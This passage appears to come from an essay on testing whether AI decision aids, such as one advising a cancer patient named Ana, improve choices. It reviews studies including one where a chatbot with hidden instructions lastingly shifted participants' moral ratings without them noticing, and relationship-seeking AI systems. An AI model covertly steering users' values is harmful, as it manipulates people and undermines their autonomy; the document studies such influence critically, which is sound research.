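This is some evidence that people want more from an adviser than agreement. But the researchers inferred each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire. A participant who cares deeply about her friends may still have wanted to stay at home, in which case the adviser that seemed to challenge her was agreeing with her. The preference also disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as replying to an apology.

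The study measured which adviser people chose, not whether they decided better. Park and his co-authors say they can't tell whether anyone reconsidered a decision. An adviser's popularity may be poor evidence of its effects. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery win to give to a malaria charity after talking with ChatGPT, another person or nobody. They preferred the AI system's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) also reports that AI systems designed to seek a relationship with users improved users' mood during conversations, but the improvement shrank over time and did not lead to better long-term well-being.

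### Peers in place of experts

An earlier project asked people to judge whether a change of values was wise. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted to find values for training AI systems without appointing experts to choose them. They asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to difficult messages, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Their method builds a "moral graph" in four steps:

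1. GPT-4 interviews each participant about what they would pay attention to in such a situation. It looks for something more specific than a slogan such as "pro-life", perhaps helping the girl find people with more life experience to talk to.
2. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one participant's value to another's.
3. Participants read the stories and say whether the person in each one became wiser.
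4. If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one.

In their definition, one value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with something else that matters.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that passes support along the arrows. If some participants judge value A wiser than value B, and others judge value C wiser than A, the support for A also counts towards C.

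As the researchers included more participants' judgments, a value called "Informed Autonomy" rose to the top of the ranking. It was the most common value among women who had had or considered an abortion, although it came up in only 22% of their 60 conversations. In a simple vote count, its rank fell slightly. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that their method can find expertise without anyone defining it in advance. The result is promising, but it concerns one value in one scenario, and it shows expertise only if experience of a decision makes someone's values wiser.

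Most participants (89%) said their own value had a fair place in the graph. The graph was also consistent, with only one small cycle (a set of arrows that leads back to where it started). But GPT-4 had written the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. If GPT-4's biases tended to steer its stories towards certain values, and participants agreed with most of the stories, the graph would be consistent even if participants had no shared view of wisdom. To test this, the researchers could have GPT-4 write every story in both directions. If majorities approved of both versions, they would be responding to the storytelling.

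*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) has since made the method part of a broader programme for aligning institutions as well as AI systems. It uses the moral graph as an example of the "thick models of value" it proposes for this purpose, and credits the method with identifying the criteria that guide people's decisions rather than just their slogans.

To judge Ana's change of mind in this way, former patients could read about a woman whose goal changes from living as long as possible to being fully present for her family. If most of them thought she had become wiser, that would count in favour of Ana's change. But they would be judging from a short story, and its writer would decide whether to mention the woman's granddaughter.

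### When the aid influences the standard

Blair's AI system helped shape the labels that the researchers used to score it, and Gemma scored discussions that it had prepared people for. Both are examples of contamination, in which an aid influences the standard it is judged by. The problem would be worse in a trial that used extended deliberation as the standard and also let the aid guide that deliberation.

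Suppose 100 patients face Ana's choice, and 40 of them would choose the milder treatment after months of deliberation without the aid. After an hour with the aid, 60 choose it. If the patients then deliberate for months with the aid, and it keeps pushing them the same way, all 100 may stick to their choices, and the aid will appear to be right every time. But at least 20 of those choices differ from the ones the patients would have made after months without the aid, so by that standard its score is at most 80%.

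Waiting before the later deliberation helps only if the influence fades. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured had almost disappeared by the next task, but Teng, Zhong and colleagues found a longer effect in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). Their 53 participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot with hidden instructions then tried to change some of the ratings. When it argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for a more lenient view, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and was 7.0 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so asking Ana whether she felt pushed would not be a reliable check.

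The chatbot was designed to push high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme answers also tend to move this way when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Ana's aid was not meant to persuade her, so its influence might well be weaker, but researchers still can't assume that two weeks is long enough.

An aid's influence can also reach the later deliberation through other people. Ana may repeat its questions to her sister, or look for former patients who share the priorities it helped her state. A nurse who reads the conversation may adopt its emphasis. Switching to another company's AI system might not help either, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini shifted the values of Rahman's participants in very similar directions.

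### A proposed test of Ana's adviser

The following trial is a proposal drawn from this evidence, not an established method. It would need several hundred patients who face the same choice as Ana and can safely wait a few weeks. Before anyone uses the aid, the researchers record each patient's preferred treatment, factual beliefs and priorities. They then randomly assign some patients, including Ana, to use the aid. The trial has four steps:

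1. Experts check Ana's factual beliefs but do not recommend a treatment.
2. Ana deliberates again later, without the aid.
3. Comparable patients deliberate by different routes, also without the aid.
4. The researchers compare Ana's choice with the range of choices those patients make.

For the factual check, two oncologists who don't know which option Ana prefers ask her how long each treatment usually extends life, how common severe fatigue is and whether she could switch later. They record her mistakes before correcting them, so that the trial includes any the aid introduced. They describe the extra year both as a gain and as a loss, and then Ana chooses again. The check rules out a choice that depends on a mistake about the listed facts, but it takes specialists' time for every patient and doesn't test Ana's new priorities.

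At least two weeks later, Ana goes through the decision again with a nurse who has not seen the conversation. This helps rule out a passing influence, but only if the researchers also question patients who never used the aid, because some people change their minds anyway. Suppose 15% of those patients switch treatments over the two weeks, compared with 25% of the aid's users. The difference suggests that about one user in ten chose under an influence that later wore off, but if Ana switches, nobody can tell whether she is one of them.

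The main drawback of this step is delay. Some cancers need prompt treatment, and Ana may be sicker by the second conversation, which could change her preference for reasons unrelated to the aid. If she keeps her choice, that may be because the aid's influence has lasted.

Patients who never used the aid can help to detect a lasting influence. The researchers look for people whose priorities resemble the ones Ana recorded before her conversation. Matching them to her later priorities would build the aid's influence into the comparison. If the researchers use a preference predictor to find the matches, they should train it only on answers from people who had not used the aid. They then randomly assign 50 of these patients to each of several routes. The results might look like these invented figures:

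| Route, without the aid | Share choosing the milder treatment |
|---|---|
| Nurse, then former patients | 62% |
| Former patients, then nurse | 44% |
| Written questions, answered alone | 50% |
| Discussion with family and a counsellor | 40% |

Using several routes prevents the researchers from mistaking the effect of one nurse or one reading order for the outcome of deliberation in general. It is also the most expensive part of the trial because it takes 200 patients who resemble Ana, and even with that many, the gap between 62% and 44% could be due to chance. The researchers should publish their list of acceptable routes before they see any results. Even then, the patients resemble Ana only on the traits somebody measured, and all the routes could share a bias, such as a hospital culture that favours aggressive treatment.

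Finally, the researchers compare Ana's choice with the whole range. Many patients chose each treatment on every route, so her choice does not count against the aid. If hardly anyone on any route had made the same choice, the researchers would have reason to look more closely at her conversation, though she might simply have unusual priorities.

The aid itself must be judged separately from any one user's choice. If 55% of its users with priorities like Ana's chose the milder treatment, that share would be within the range produced by the other routes. If 90% did, the aid would be pushing people further toward that treatment than any of the other routes, even though nobody could show that a particular user had chosen wrongly.

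A bad aid can pass a test that only checks whether patients' choices fall within a range. If the aid told patients to toss a coin, about half would choose the milder treatment, which is within the range for patients like Ana. The researchers could catch this by repeating the comparison with patients who have clearer priorities. For example, 85% of patients who start out putting comfort first might choose the milder treatment on every route, while only 50% would with the coin. For patients as evenly balanced as Ana, the researchers can't tell a thoughtful aid from a coin by the choices alone, so human raters would also have to read the conversations.

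Suppose Ana passes every step, and the raters find that the aid asked fair questions. The aid may have freed her from feeling that she owed her children the extra year. Or it may have led her to give up a hope that she would have kept if it had asked about her granddaughter before asking about an ordinary good day. The trial could give the same result in both cases.
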